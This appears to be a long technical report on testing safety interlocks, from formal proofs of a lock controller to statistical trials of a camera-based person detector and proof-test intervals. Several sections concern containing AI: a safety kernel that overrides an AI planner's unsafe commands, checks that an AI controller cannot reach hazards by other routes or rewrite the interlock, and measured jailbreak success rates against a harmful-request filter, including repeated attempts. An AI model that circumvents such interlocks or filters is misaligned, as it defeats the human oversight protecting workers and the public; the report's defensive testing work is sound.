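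The Princess Marijke complex in the Netherlands has two ship locks and a flood barrier between the Rhine and a canal to Amsterdam. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (Groote and Volk, 2025) models its controller in 374 lines, including what happens when sensors, lights or motors fail. The model has 1.6 × 10¹⁵ states, so a tester who checked one state per second would need about 50 million years to check them all. Groote and Volk used a computer to prove that the model meets all 53 requirements, which took between 4 minutes and 31 hours for each.

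Many of the requirements are prohibitions. For example, a lock's gates must not open while the gates at the other end are open, and nothing may move in emergency mode. A controller that never moved anything would meet all of these, so the researchers also required that the barrier can always be closed and that a ship can always pass. The controller must command the barrier's traffic lights to turn red before closing it, but does not wait for confirmation that they have. If it did, a broken bulb could stop the barrier from closing and leave the land behind it open to flooding.

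The checks exposed several oversights in the model, which the researchers repaired. They also found faults in an earlier controller design that another team had generated automatically from a list of requirements. That design could start the barrier's motors in emergency mode because the list omitted the rule against it, and the other team's simulations had not revealed this. The national standard also requires the lights to turn red in an emergency, which the design failed to do.

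None of this shows whether the software running the locks today is correct. Groote and Volk worked mainly from public information and deliberately avoided detailed discussions with the operator. Some of the desired behaviour is also unsettled. When they asked experts whether the lights may return to green during an emergency, the experts called the question interesting but did not answer it.

### Jefferson Lab's personnel safety system

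The Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in the United States has used formal methods on software for its personnel safety system, an installed interlock that keeps people away from a one-megawatt electron beam. The system has more than 2,200 input and output channels and 18 safety controllers, and it must stop a stray beam within a few milliseconds. Metcalf describes the work in *Implementing a Personnel Safety System for a Particle Accelerator Facility*, an article published by the maker of the design software.

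The engineers first draw each block of logic as a model. A tool then uses formal methods to generate test cases that exercise every part of the block, and marks any part it cannot reach as a design error. Some of these cases are ones a person would be unlikely to try, such as a minimum duration of 2,147,483,392 milliseconds, or almost 25 days.

The tool has no information about what the block is supposed to do, so a group of engineers reviews the expected outputs in a checklist. The engineers then re-enter the logic by hand in the controller's own programming language and run the same test cases on it to find typing mistakes. Full coverage means the tests exercise every part of the logic, which is weaker than proving a property in every state. Metcalf does not list particular faults that the method caught.

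### Proposed safety functions for automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes several safety functions for such laboratories:

- **Operating limits.** Engineers write the permitted temperatures, pressures, chemical combinations and robot positions as mathematical constraints.
- **A command filter.** If the AI's command would lead out of the safe region, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe command. For example, if the AI requests 900 watts of heating and the safe maximum is 600, the heater gets 600.
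- **A staged procedure.** Before any operation, the system reserves the equipment, simulates the whole operation and checks the result against the limits. It then carries out the operation, confirms the outcome, and aborts if any stage fails.
- **A safety kernel.** A small trusted program makes the final decision on each operation.

The paper lists the kernel's decision logic, the filter and the emergency shutdown sequence as candidates for formal proof, but says that sensor drivers and communications would usually receive only ordinary testing.

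The complete combination is a proposal, which the paper supports with examples from other groups' systems and with benchmarks on which AI models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. The benchmarks are a reason to want an interlock, but they do not test this one. In one example, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once, a simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, and the kernel rejects the plan. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. To function-test the kernel in a real laboratory, testers would submit a plan that is known to cause overheating and confirm that the kernel rejects it. They should repeat the test with a wrong quantity in the inventory records, because the kernel's decision depends on the accuracy of the simulation's inputs.

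### What a proof leaves to test

**The code may not match the model.** The Therac-25 skipped its turntable check whenever a one-byte variable returned to zero. A model that treated the variable as an ordinary whole number, which would never return to zero, would have "proved" that the check always ran. Benjumea and colleagues have a similar gap in their nuclear inspection robot, because their proof covers a model written in a different language from the program that passes on or blocks movement commands.

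Testers therefore still need to run function tests on the final program in its real controller, preferably with the test cases that the engineers used on the model. They also need to do all the path checks, because "door 2" is only a name in the proof, and nothing there connects it to the right cable.

**The proved property may be the wrong one.** Benjumea and colleagues required their robot to stop immediately when an obstacle came within 5 centimetres. Their checking tool could not express deadlines, so they proved only that if the safety program records the robot as too close, it eventually records the robot as stopped, with no limit on how long this takes. The program also records "stopped" as soon as it has sent the stop command, whether or not the wheels have stopped turning. *Safe-SDL* nevertheless presents this work as an example of proving that a robot stops within a specified time.

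In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time the researchers put an obstacle in its way, and these tests are better evidence that the wheels stop than the proof is. Speed still matters, because the same model of rover can travel at about 3 metres per second, and Nesti and colleagues used it with a lidar scan every 100 milliseconds. At that speed it covers 30 centimetres between scans, six times the stopping threshold. A function test therefore has to time the stop and measure the remaining distance to the obstacle at the highest speed the robot can reach.

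The proof also doesn't cover failure of the safety program itself. The robot keeps moving unless a stop message arrives, whereas the robot cell's arm moves only while every input supplies a signal. To test this, testers should shut down the safety program and then place an obstacle in front of the robot.

**The sensors may miss the hazard.** Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who is missing from the system's description of the scene, so that formally correct reasoning can still lead to a collision. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated laboratory that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass measurement could not tell them apart, so the system went on to the next step. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

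The rover's monitor has a simpler blind spot, because it uses distances only from the front and the two front corners. The designers intended the rover to move only forward, but the network's output can be negative, which would mean reverse. A tester should command reverse and confirm that the rover stays still. In general, testers need to cover this gap with end-to-end tests that present the real hazard to the real sensor in every place where someone might be. A sensor that relies on a trained model also needs a large statistical test.

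**The AI may reach the hazard by another route.** In the rover, only the protected part of the computer can send commands to the motors. The robot cell's AI controller likewise cannot close the power switches. But the gripper might run on a separate compressed-air supply. The arm would then stop when someone entered, but the AI could still open the gripper and drop a heavy part on them. The AI might also be able to change the interlock's settings over a network connection.

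The testers need to trace every route from the AI to a source of energy and check that a stop blocks each one. With the arm stopped, they should have the AI controller command every device it can reach, including the gripper and the conveyor, and confirm that nothing dangerous moves. They should then try to change the interlock's program, detection threshold and bypasses from the AI's computer, and every attempt should fail.

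### When the AI and the interlock fail together

Suppose the AI controller also steers the arm away from people it detects. Someone then gets hurt only if the controller and the interlock both fail. If each fails on 1% of demands and the failures are independent, both fail on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures have a cause that defeats both. With p as the failure probability of each channel and β as the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

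$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.001+0.000081 \approx 0.11\%$$

That is about 11 times the figure for independent channels, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth of failures that the channels share. Making each channel ten times more reliable lowers the total only to about 0.01%, whereas independent channels would reach 0.0001%. Similarly, if the cell's two power switches shared a tenth of their failures, they would fail together about once in 10,000 demands instead of once in a million.

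An AI and its interlock can share more than is obvious from the drawings.

| Shared item | How it can defeat both | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare or dirt hides a person from both | Cover the lens and check that the arm stops; give the interlock its own sensor |
| Power supply | A dip in voltage freezes both computers while the arm still has power | Lower the supply voltage gradually while the arm moves |
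| Network | The AI's traffic delays the stop command | Flood the network and time a stop |
| Training data | Neither model has learned to recognise someone lying down | Test both with pictures from another source |
| Supplier | The same engineers misread the requirement, or one update breaks both | Have outsiders write the tests; update the two at different times |

Metcalf warns that any error in software copied to redundant controllers becomes a common cause of failure, as it did in the Ariane 5's two guidance units. *Synergistic Simplex* makes the same point about learned components and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

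Complete separation adds cost, size and weight. Because small robots may not have room for two computers, Nesti and colleagues put the AI and the safety software on one chip and kept them apart with a small program called a hypervisor. Benjumea and colleagues used the same lidar and computer for the AI and the safety system in their prototype, and aim to separate the two later. If a shared chip overheats or loses power, both the AI and the safety software can fail, which makes the power-failure test more important.

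Testers have to present the same demands to both channels and count how often they fail together, because testing each channel alone cannot reveal what fraction of failures have a shared cause. If each channel fails on 1% of 10,000 demands, the expected number of joint failures is about one if the channels fail independently, and about 11 if a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause.

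## Testing an interlock that relies on a trained model

The robot cell has a camera system because no simple sensor can reliably detect a technician who is still inside when the doors close. A pressure mat would miss someone who had climbed onto the conveyor, and a dropped box of parts would set it off. Other interlocks need a trained model for the same reason. A press may have to stop when a part has a hairline crack, or an AI service may have to refuse a request for help with a weapon.

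If a tester opens an interlocked door twenty times, the result will be the same each time unless something breaks. A camera system that stops a robot when a person enters may detect one person and miss another, so testers have to measure how often it fails. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's unchanged edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, treats the two cases separately. Testers repeat an on-site test of a stopping function several times, but they test the detection of people on a large collection of examples, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the confidence required.

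### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

For the camera system, one trial is one entry by one person. A missed detection is an entry in which the model fails to remove its "no person present" signal within the time that the safe-distance calculation allows. A false alarm is a picture of an empty cell for which the model removes the signal.

Testers count misses per entry and false alarms per picture, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. At 25 pictures a second, a model that classifies 99.9% of pictures of an empty cell correctly would still stop the arm every 40 seconds on average.

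The model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person. A conventional program removes the signal if the score is at or above a decision threshold, which was 0.6 in the sample test record. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, as in these invented figures.

| Threshold | Misses in 10,000 entries | False alarms per million empty pictures | False stops a day at 25 pictures a second |
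|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 40 | 86 |

A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that someone is there. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving confident wrong answers, so a slightly lower threshold might not have caught a person the model missed.

The engineers should set the threshold before the acceptance trials, using other data. If they pick the threshold that gives the best results in the trials, they will have fitted it to those particular entries, and the measured miss rate will probably be lower than the real one.

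### Three misses in 10,000 trials

Suppose the camera system misses three of 10,000 entries. The observed miss rate is 0.03%, but a somewhat worse system could have produced the same result by luck. The formula for a run without failures does not apply here, so the testers look for the miss rate p at which three or fewer misses would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10000}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{10000-k}=0.05$$

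The solution, p ≈ 0.078%, is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A system with that miss rate would miss about eight entries in 10,000 on average, and would miss three or fewer only about 5% of the time.

The same calculation gives the number of trials a buyer should ask for. To support the claim that the system misses fewer than one entry in 1,000, the testers need:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed |
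|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The zero-miss plan needs the fewest test entries, but it often rejects good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.03% has a 41% chance of getting through 2,995 entries without a miss, and a 79% chance of missing no more than three in 7,750. A supplier who is confident in the product may therefore prefer the longer test.

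The buyer and supplier have to agree on the plan before testing starts. A supplier who starts with the zero-miss plan and moves down the table after each miss gets several chances to pass, so the combined chance of accepting a bad system is more than 5%. Retraining the model after a miss restarts the count.

### Two hundred trials at night

Now suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 trials took place at night, and that all three misses were in daylight. The 200 night trials without a miss give an upper bound of 1.5% on the night miss rate, about 19 times the bound for all 10,000 trials. A system that missed one person in 100 at night would still have a 13% chance of passing all 200.

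If half of the real entries are at night, the testers can rule out only average miss rates above about 0.8%, roughly ten times the headline figure. For night staff, only the night miss rate matters, whatever the average is.

The buyer therefore needs a list of operating conditions, with enough trials in each. A modest list for the cell might have four kinds of lighting (daylight, low sun, lamps only, one lamp failed), five postures, four kinds of clothing and three degrees of concealment behind the equipment, which makes 240 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% in every combination would take 2,995 × 240 = 718,800 entries without a miss, or 2.7 years of continuous testing at two minutes per entry.

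Testers can save time by testing each value of each condition instead of every combination. One entry by a crouching person in dark overalls counts towards both "crouching" and "dark overalls". With five postures, 14,975 well-balanced entries give each posture its 2,995, and every kind of lighting and clothing gets more than that. This takes three weeks. But each pairing of posture and lighting gets only about 750 entries, enough for a bound of 0.4%, and each of the 240 full combinations gets about 62, enough for a bound of about 5%. The testers should add entries where the hazard analysis suggests that two conditions make each other worse, such as lying down and a failed lamp.

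### False stops and the temptation to bypass

At one false alarm per million pictures, a camera system that judges ten pictures a second, or 864,000 a day, causes about 0.9 false stops a day. The cell's camera takes 25 pictures a second, so it causes about 2.2 false stops a day, or nearly 800 a year. If someone is inside at a dangerous moment ten times a year, about 99% of the stops that staff see are false.

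Staff who have to restart the arm after two false stops a day will be tempted to bypass the camera system, and bypassing it can do more harm than its misses. If they bypass it for one shift in 20, it protects nobody during those shifts, so its probability of failure on demand is at least 5%, more than 60 times the 0.078% bound on its misses. A threshold of 0.4 would probably be more dangerous in use, despite looking safer in the trials, because few teams would tolerate 86 false stops a day without bypassing the system.

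The requirements should therefore include a limit on false stops, and the testers should check it. If the buyer accepts one false stop a week, the testers can run the cell for three weeks. If the true rate were one a week, they would have only a 5% chance of seeing no false stops in that time. The cell must do its ordinary work during the test, with deliveries, cleaning, changing sunlight and moving parts.

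Designers can reduce false stops by requiring two successive pictures with a high score before the signal disappears. Waiting for the second picture adds 64 mm to the safe distance. The requirement helps against momentary glitches, but not against a reflection that lasts an hour each afternoon, because the reflection will appear in thousands of successive pictures.

The rule can also cause misses if the model's answer keeps changing from one picture to the next. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a critical review of TR 5469, describes the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's experimental automated cars killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The car had sensed her, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting during the five seconds before the collision. A test that scored single pictures might have counted many of those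 pictures as detections. Testers should therefore score whole entries, from the first picture to the stop.

### Choosing the trials

TR 5469 links the choice of test data to the hazard analysis with four criteria. Every hazardous situation in the analysis needs matching test data, and those data need to cover its reasonable variations. The data for each situation must be plentiful and diverse enough. The model's output should also stay stable when the input changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

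The safety requirements should list the lighting, postures and clothing in which the interlock is meant to work, with their limits. If the list excludes darkness, something has to enforce that limit. A light meter can do this by removing the "no person present" signal when the cell is too dark. Simple limits work less well against unfamiliar pictures, such as one of a person in a costume that the model has never seen. TR 5469 notes that such limits are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the input has many dimensions, as a picture does.

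**Data kept apart from training.** A model can do well on pictures it has already learned from, so the trials need new ones. The testers should separate the data by person, day and preferably site. Setting aside every tenth picture is not enough, because at 25 pictures a second the next picture is almost identical. TR 5469 suggests securing this independence through process management, tools or a different testing team or organisation. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for a check used to decide when to stop training, so a supplier's "validation accuracy" is no substitute for validation on site.

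The labels matter as much as the pictures. If the people who label 10,000 entries get 0.1% of them wrong, about ten labels will be wrong, compared with three real misses. Two people should label each entry independently, and a third should settle disagreements. A second model can check labels with little effort, but if it was trained on the same data as the interlock's model, it is likely to make the same mistakes.

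**Staged trials with real equipment.** People walk, crouch and lie down in the real cell, in front of the installed camera at its final height and angle. For each batch of trials, the testers move the arm to a different position and isolate it from its power. For entries with the arm moving, they use a dummy instead of a person. They first check, using matched entries, that the model responds to the dummy as it does to people. TR 5469 notes that physical tests capture random effects nobody thought to simulate, but are too slow and expensive to explore many variations.

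The testers also look for failures by trying deliberately difficult cases, such as someone half hidden behind a carton, dirt on the lens, or overalls the colour of the floor. They can also change the brightness of pictures that the model handled correctly, or mirror them, and check that the answer stays the same. They should count these trials separately, because difficult cases are more common in them than in real use. Suppose the model misses 10 of 500 entries by people crouching behind the conveyor, or 2%. If such entries make up 1% of real ones, they add 0.02 percentage points to the overall miss rate, but the 2% is still the figure that matters to whoever cleans behind the conveyor.

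A simulator can produce a million entries overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, and the exact position of each simulated person is known. TR 5469 asks whether the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the faults in question, has correct code, and reproduces real measurements.

To check the last of these, the testers can stage 1,000 entries in the cell, recreate them in the simulator and compare the model's results entry by entry. The total number of misses can match even when the simulator does not reproduce their causes, for example if the model misses five entries in each set but only one of those entries is common to both.

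Even a perfect match supports only a limited claim. A real miss either appears in the simulation too or is one that the simulator got wrong:

$$P(\text{real miss}) \le P(\text{simulated miss}) + P(\text{real miss, simulated detection})$$

A million simulated entries without a miss put a very low upper bound on the miss rate in simulation. Finding no disagreement in 1,000 matched pairs of real and simulated entries gives an upper bound of 0.3% on how often the two disagree. The 1,000 real entries alone would have given the same bound on the real miss rate, so the million simulated ones have not improved it. To claim a lower rate, the testers need a separate argument that the simulator stays accurate in conditions they never staged. Simulation is most useful for finding combinations of conditions that cause misses, which the testers can then stage for real.

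### A filter for harmful requests

Testers can measure a filter on an AI service in the same way, using harmful requests in place of people and harmless ones in place of the empty cell. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two trained filters, one on what users send to a language model and one on what it returns. The filters targeted requests for dangerous scientific information, mainly about chemical weapons.

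To measure missed detections, the researchers generated 10,000 attempts to obtain such information. 86% of the attempts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. To measure false alarms, they used a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, in which the filters raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The filters also increased the computing cost by 23.7%. An earlier version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a general way around it, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

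The sample of attempts is large enough to give a precise figure, with an upper bound of about 4.8%. The false-alarm figure is less certain because it rests on about 19 conversations. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 extra refusals daily.

A miss rate of 4.4% falls numerically within safety integrity level 1, but that comparison assumes that demands arrive by chance. A technician does not look for a posture that the camera misses, whereas someone trying to defeat a filter chooses each request and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give about an even chance that at least one succeeds. The safety function should therefore include the limit on attempts before the service suspends an account, and the testers should check that limit too.

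Testers need a separate sample for each condition here as well. A filter tested mostly on short English requests may have a much higher miss rate in another language or in a long conversation, just as the camera system may have at night. Graders may also disagree on whether a chemistry answer is harmful, so the test report should state how often they disagreed.

### What the standards say

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard's software part advises against AI above safety integrity level 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1.

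A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. The catalogue entry for its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026 and still lists the document as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition relies on a classification from TR 5469, which has two scales. The first covers how engineers use the AI.

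| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to decide automatically | Camera system that stops the arm |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to decide | Model that reports a dirty lens to staff |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI tool that writes the stop rule |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decision | AI tool that suggests test cases |
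| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect influence | AI controller that steers the arm away from people |
| D | Outside, with no influence because of strict separation | AI controller that only chooses the packing order |

The other scale rates how well engineers can check the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I. They only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. No such methods are known for Class III. The software libraries that a neural network runs on are usually Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

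At level D, existing standards can handle any class. At every other level, TR 5469 offers no route for Class III. It also assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service. The camera system is at level A1, so it needs to qualify as Class II. TR 5469 has no test that settles this, so the engineers have to choose the properties the model needs, find a method of showing each one, and argue that the methods together are enough.

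The British Standards Institution's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the third edition's first part, applies directly to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It gives no such route for Class III, but it allows hardware running software of any class to have a safety integrity level. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a safety integrity level 2 computer running a Class III person detector, so buyers should ask what the level applies to.

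ISO and IEC do not appear to have published TS 22440 yet. The comment period for its third part, a set of worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), Reynolds & Moore's announcement of a webinar on 30 June by a voting member of the drafting group, still called it a draft that might change.

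Its requirements are therefore not final. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for part 1, says that part 1 will set requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. These will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Engineers will have to use part 1 together with the existing standards. In a conference abstract, the certification company exida says the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods are adequate or crucial ones are missing.

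Carmakers already have a published document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024). It describes the safety properties that a carmaker can use to argue that a vehicle's AI poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. The robot cell's buyer can borrow its approach but cannot use it to claim compliance for a machine.

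None of these documents specifies how many trials the camera system needs. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by an engineer at a consultancy, says that the third edition makes some provision for algorithms of this kind but leaves open how much statistical testing is enough. The writer does not consider the subject ready yet, and suggests it will be at about the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

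### Whether the model earns any safety credit

Safety credit is the reduction in risk that an analysis attributes to a protective measure. Suppose that once a year, the doors close while a technician is still in the cell, unnoticed. Before each restart, a colleague searches the cell, and the search fails one time in 100. Without the camera system, the arm would start with someone inside about once in 100 years. If the company's limit is once in 1,000 years, the company needs to reduce the risk by another factor of ten, and the dispute is over whether the model can provide that reduction.

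One position is that the camera system cannot be credited with the factor of ten in risk reduction. The analysis then treats the system as absent, and the company gets the factor of ten another way, for example with a lock that keeps the arm from starting until every key is back. Each person who enters must carry one of the keys. The company keeps the model as an extra safeguard. This moves the model to level C in TR 5469, which includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

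Ladkin's main argument for this position is that the methods in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical testing, the obvious alternative, is controversial for safety software. Other standards committees have also been cautious. ISO (2021), a report on machine learning in machinery, excludes safety sensors that use AI from its scope. A planned amendment to the railway software standard (iTeh Standards, *Railway Applications*) would acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

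The other position allows the model limited credit inside a suitable architecture. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a set of slides for process engineers, places the model under a supervisor with a simple backup, much as in the Simplex architecture. Myklebust et al. expect AI inside a safety function only in rare cases, and they add project stages for data preparation, training and monitoring that existing standards do not cover. The IET, a British engineering institution, accepts in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that AI does not fit conventional good practice, and wants engineers to close the gap with alternative safety arguments.

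In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at a sensor maker, explains the case for credit in terms of blame. If an accident happened today, people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI. One day they might ask why he had not used it, if it would have prevented the accident. Some of his colleagues think that day will never come, and others think it has already come for simpler applications.

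The no-credit position is better whenever a conventional measure can provide the necessary protection, as the personal keys can here. It does not help where only the model can detect the hazard, because treating the model as absent then means accepting the full risk or shutting the process down.

In those cases the size of the claimed risk reduction matters more than the principle. At two minutes per entry, showing a miss rate below 0.1% in all 240 combinations of conditions would take 2.7 years. Claiming a tenfold risk reduction requires only a miss rate below 10%, which takes 29 entries per combination without a miss, or 6,960 entries in ten days of testing. A claim of "fewer than one in 10, in every listed condition" is far weaker than the headline bound of 0.078%, but it also covers cases such as a person lying down at night with a lamp out.

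With 240 results, some combinations may still pass by luck. If 20 of them had a miss rate of 10%, on average about one would get through its 29 entries without a miss. The factor of ten also depends on the search and the camera system failing independently. A failed lamp could hide the technician from both, so the testers should send a colleague to search the cell in the conditions where the model does worst.

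## Periodic tests and retesting after a change

The acceptance trials measured the robot cell as it was over a few weeks. Since then, relay contacts have worn, dust has settled on the camera's lens, and the supplier has offered an improved model. Proof tests are meant to detect the wear and the dust. Installing the new model would require revalidation, and it is difficult to decide how much of the original testing to repeat.

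### How hidden faults accumulate

A crushed cable at door 2 changes nothing that anyone can see, so the fault remains until a test or an accident reveals it. Suppose such hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability that one has arisen by t hours after a clean test is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}\approx\lambda t$$

The approximation works while λt is small, which for Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, means below 0.1. The probability is zero just after a test and climbs to λT just before the next one, T hours later. A demand can come at any moment in between, so engineers use the average, which gives the formula from the start of the report:

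$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\lambda t\,dt=\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The correct average probability for a logic unit is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Goteti prints twice that, 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, which is the probability on the last day of the ten years.

Green and Bell apply the formula to a whole safety function with 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ hidden dangerous faults per hour. With a test every year, the average probability of failure on demand is 0.7%, which is in the level 2 range. With a test every two years it is 1.4%, and the same equipment drops to level 1. For a ten-year interval, where λT is 0.14, they give 7%, slightly above the exact average of 6.7%.

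The test interval also has to suit the demand rate. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* says a proof test is meant to find a fault before a real demand occurs, so the demand rate multiplied by the interval should be much less than one. If the cell's doors close on an unnoticed technician once a year, testing the camera system yearly makes this product one, and testing it monthly makes it one twelfth. The door switches need less attention because staff open the doors every day and would notice if the arm kept moving. However, they would not notice if only one of the two power switches had opened.

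Plants resist frequent tests because of the cost. In Green and Bell's example, a single test costs £137,550, of which £136,000 is lost production. The cell's tests take an afternoon, so it would be easy to test everything except the camera system every six months or every year, the two intervals on the slides of the 2007 Accelerator Safety Workshop.

### Tests that miss some faults

The formula assumes that each test leaves the interlock as good as new. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, slides from a Norwegian university course, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that this requires test conditions identical to those of a demand, a test that reveals every hidden fault without causing new ones, and perfect repairs. They describe these assumptions as unrealistic but sometimes close enough.

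When they are not close enough, engineers estimate the test's coverage C, the fraction of hidden dangerous faults that it finds. The rest stay in place until somebody overhauls or replaces the equipment after a longer time L:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}\approx\frac{C\lambda T}{2}+\frac{(1-C)\lambda L}{2}$$

Take a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one hidden fault in about 57 years, and a working life of ten years.

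| Coverage | Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 0.9 × 10⁻² |
| 99% | 1 year | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 × 10⁻² |
| 90% | 1 month | 0.9 × 10⁻² |
| 70% | 1 year | 3.2 × 10⁻² |

Missing a tenth of the faults nearly doubles the average and moves the interlock from level 2 to level 1. That average covers a rise from about 0.9% in the first year to 2.5% in the tenth. Monthly testing brings the average back down, but a yearly test with 99% coverage does about as well with a twelfth of the work. The 70% row is not an extreme case, because Valve Magazine (2017) gives about that coverage for a test that only confirms that a valve can move through its full travel, and possibly much less if the valve must also shut tightly.

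HSE's example shows the same effect in a valve that testers can fully close only when the plant shuts down, every four years. The valve can fail in four ways, with invented rates that add up to 0.016 a year, so its average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Between shutdowns, testers can partly close the valve, which reveals a stuck valve or a failed solenoid but not a valve that leaks when closed. Doing this every three months cuts the average to 0.015. Doing it every hour would still leave 0.014, because faults that the partial test cannot find can still go undetected for up to four years.

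HSE's guidance to its inspectors gives several reasons why tests fall short:

- Some components work only once, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions.
- The usual test may be impossible while the plant is running.
- A test may expose workers to another hazard, such as high pressure or toxic material.
- Some kinds of failure have no direct test.
- The method may be too weak to find every fault, for example in the equipment's own diagnostics.

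Green and Bell also list ordinary omissions in testing, such as not checking whether the small pipe to a pressure sensor is blocked. At the robot cell, the coverage of the camera system's test depends on how well the dummy represents a person.

Maintenance can also destroy evidence of earlier faults. Green and Bell recommend testing equipment as technicians find it, before any repair, to learn whether it would have worked. If a technician wipes the camera's lens and then runs the test, the technician will record a pass, and nobody will know that dirt had partly blocked the camera's view for the previous month.

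Each result can also be compared with earlier ones. If the arm took 350 ms to stop at acceptance and takes 380 ms a year later, the test may still pass, but the safe distance has grown by 48 mm and the brakes are probably wearing. Results from many identical devices can be used to correct the estimate of λ, the dangerous failure rate. In one example, 750 devices had 14 dangerous failures over ten years, a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. One cell with two power switches will never produce enough failures to estimate λ, so the supplier would have to pool results from all its customers.

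### After a repair and after a program change

The engineers at the 2007 workshop said that after replacing an input or output card, testers need to test only the inputs or outputs on that card. After any change to the code, testers should either revalidate the whole system or take a "graded approach", with the amount of testing in proportion to the risk. The engineers' slides mention that "compare" programs can help by listing the differences between two versions.

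The difference comes from how far a mistake can spread. A card handles a fixed set of signals, so a bad one affects those and little else, provided that the spare is the same model and revision. The workshop identified hardware revisions as a problem and stressed control of the stock of spares. It asked for validation of the full subsystem when replacing a relay required tools, and less validation for a plug-in relay, presumably because using a screwdriver can disturb neighbouring wires. It also asked for a test after equipment had operated abnormally.

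A line of code can affect any function that shares its memory. Suppose the cell's owner adds a third door, and the programmer stores its state in a memory location that the program already uses to record that the arm is waiting for a start command. Door 3 works, but the arm now restarts by itself after someone closes door 1. A compare program would show the new lines and confirm that the old ones are unchanged, even though the old ones now behave differently.

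Some suppliers are more permissive. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, for a programmable safety controller, allows testers to test only the changes to a program that has already passed a complete function test, if somebody first does a proper impact analysis, which identifies the functions a change could affect. Goteti takes both positions in the same paper. For proof tests, the paper recommends repeating every function test after new firmware is installed or a function is modified, to check that the change has not affected other functions, but it makes the extent of revalidation depend on the safety integrity level.

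Testing only the changes is reasonable for a large program made of separate blocks, when an engineer can trace which blocks read the altered data. But a mistake in the impact analysis also removes the test that would have exposed it. In the example of the third door, an analysis that missed the shared memory location would lead the testers to check only door 3. Testing all 32 combinations for the cell with three doors takes about an hour, so there is no reason to take that risk.

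All versions of these rules depend on fixed software not wearing out and on engineers being able to show that it has not changed. Goteti's proof test covers the logic unit's hardware every time, but its program only after a change. A program that gave the right outputs in January will give them again in December for the same inputs, so the testers can concentrate on cables and contacts.

### When a trained model counts as unchanged

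A frozen model on its original computer satisfies the premise. The engineers compare the checksum of the model file with the one in the signed record. The checksum covers only that file, so they also check the detection threshold, the camera software and any settings that crop or resize the pictures. They should take the checksum of the copy the computer is running, because an update can put a new file on the disk that the computer doesn't load until it restarts.

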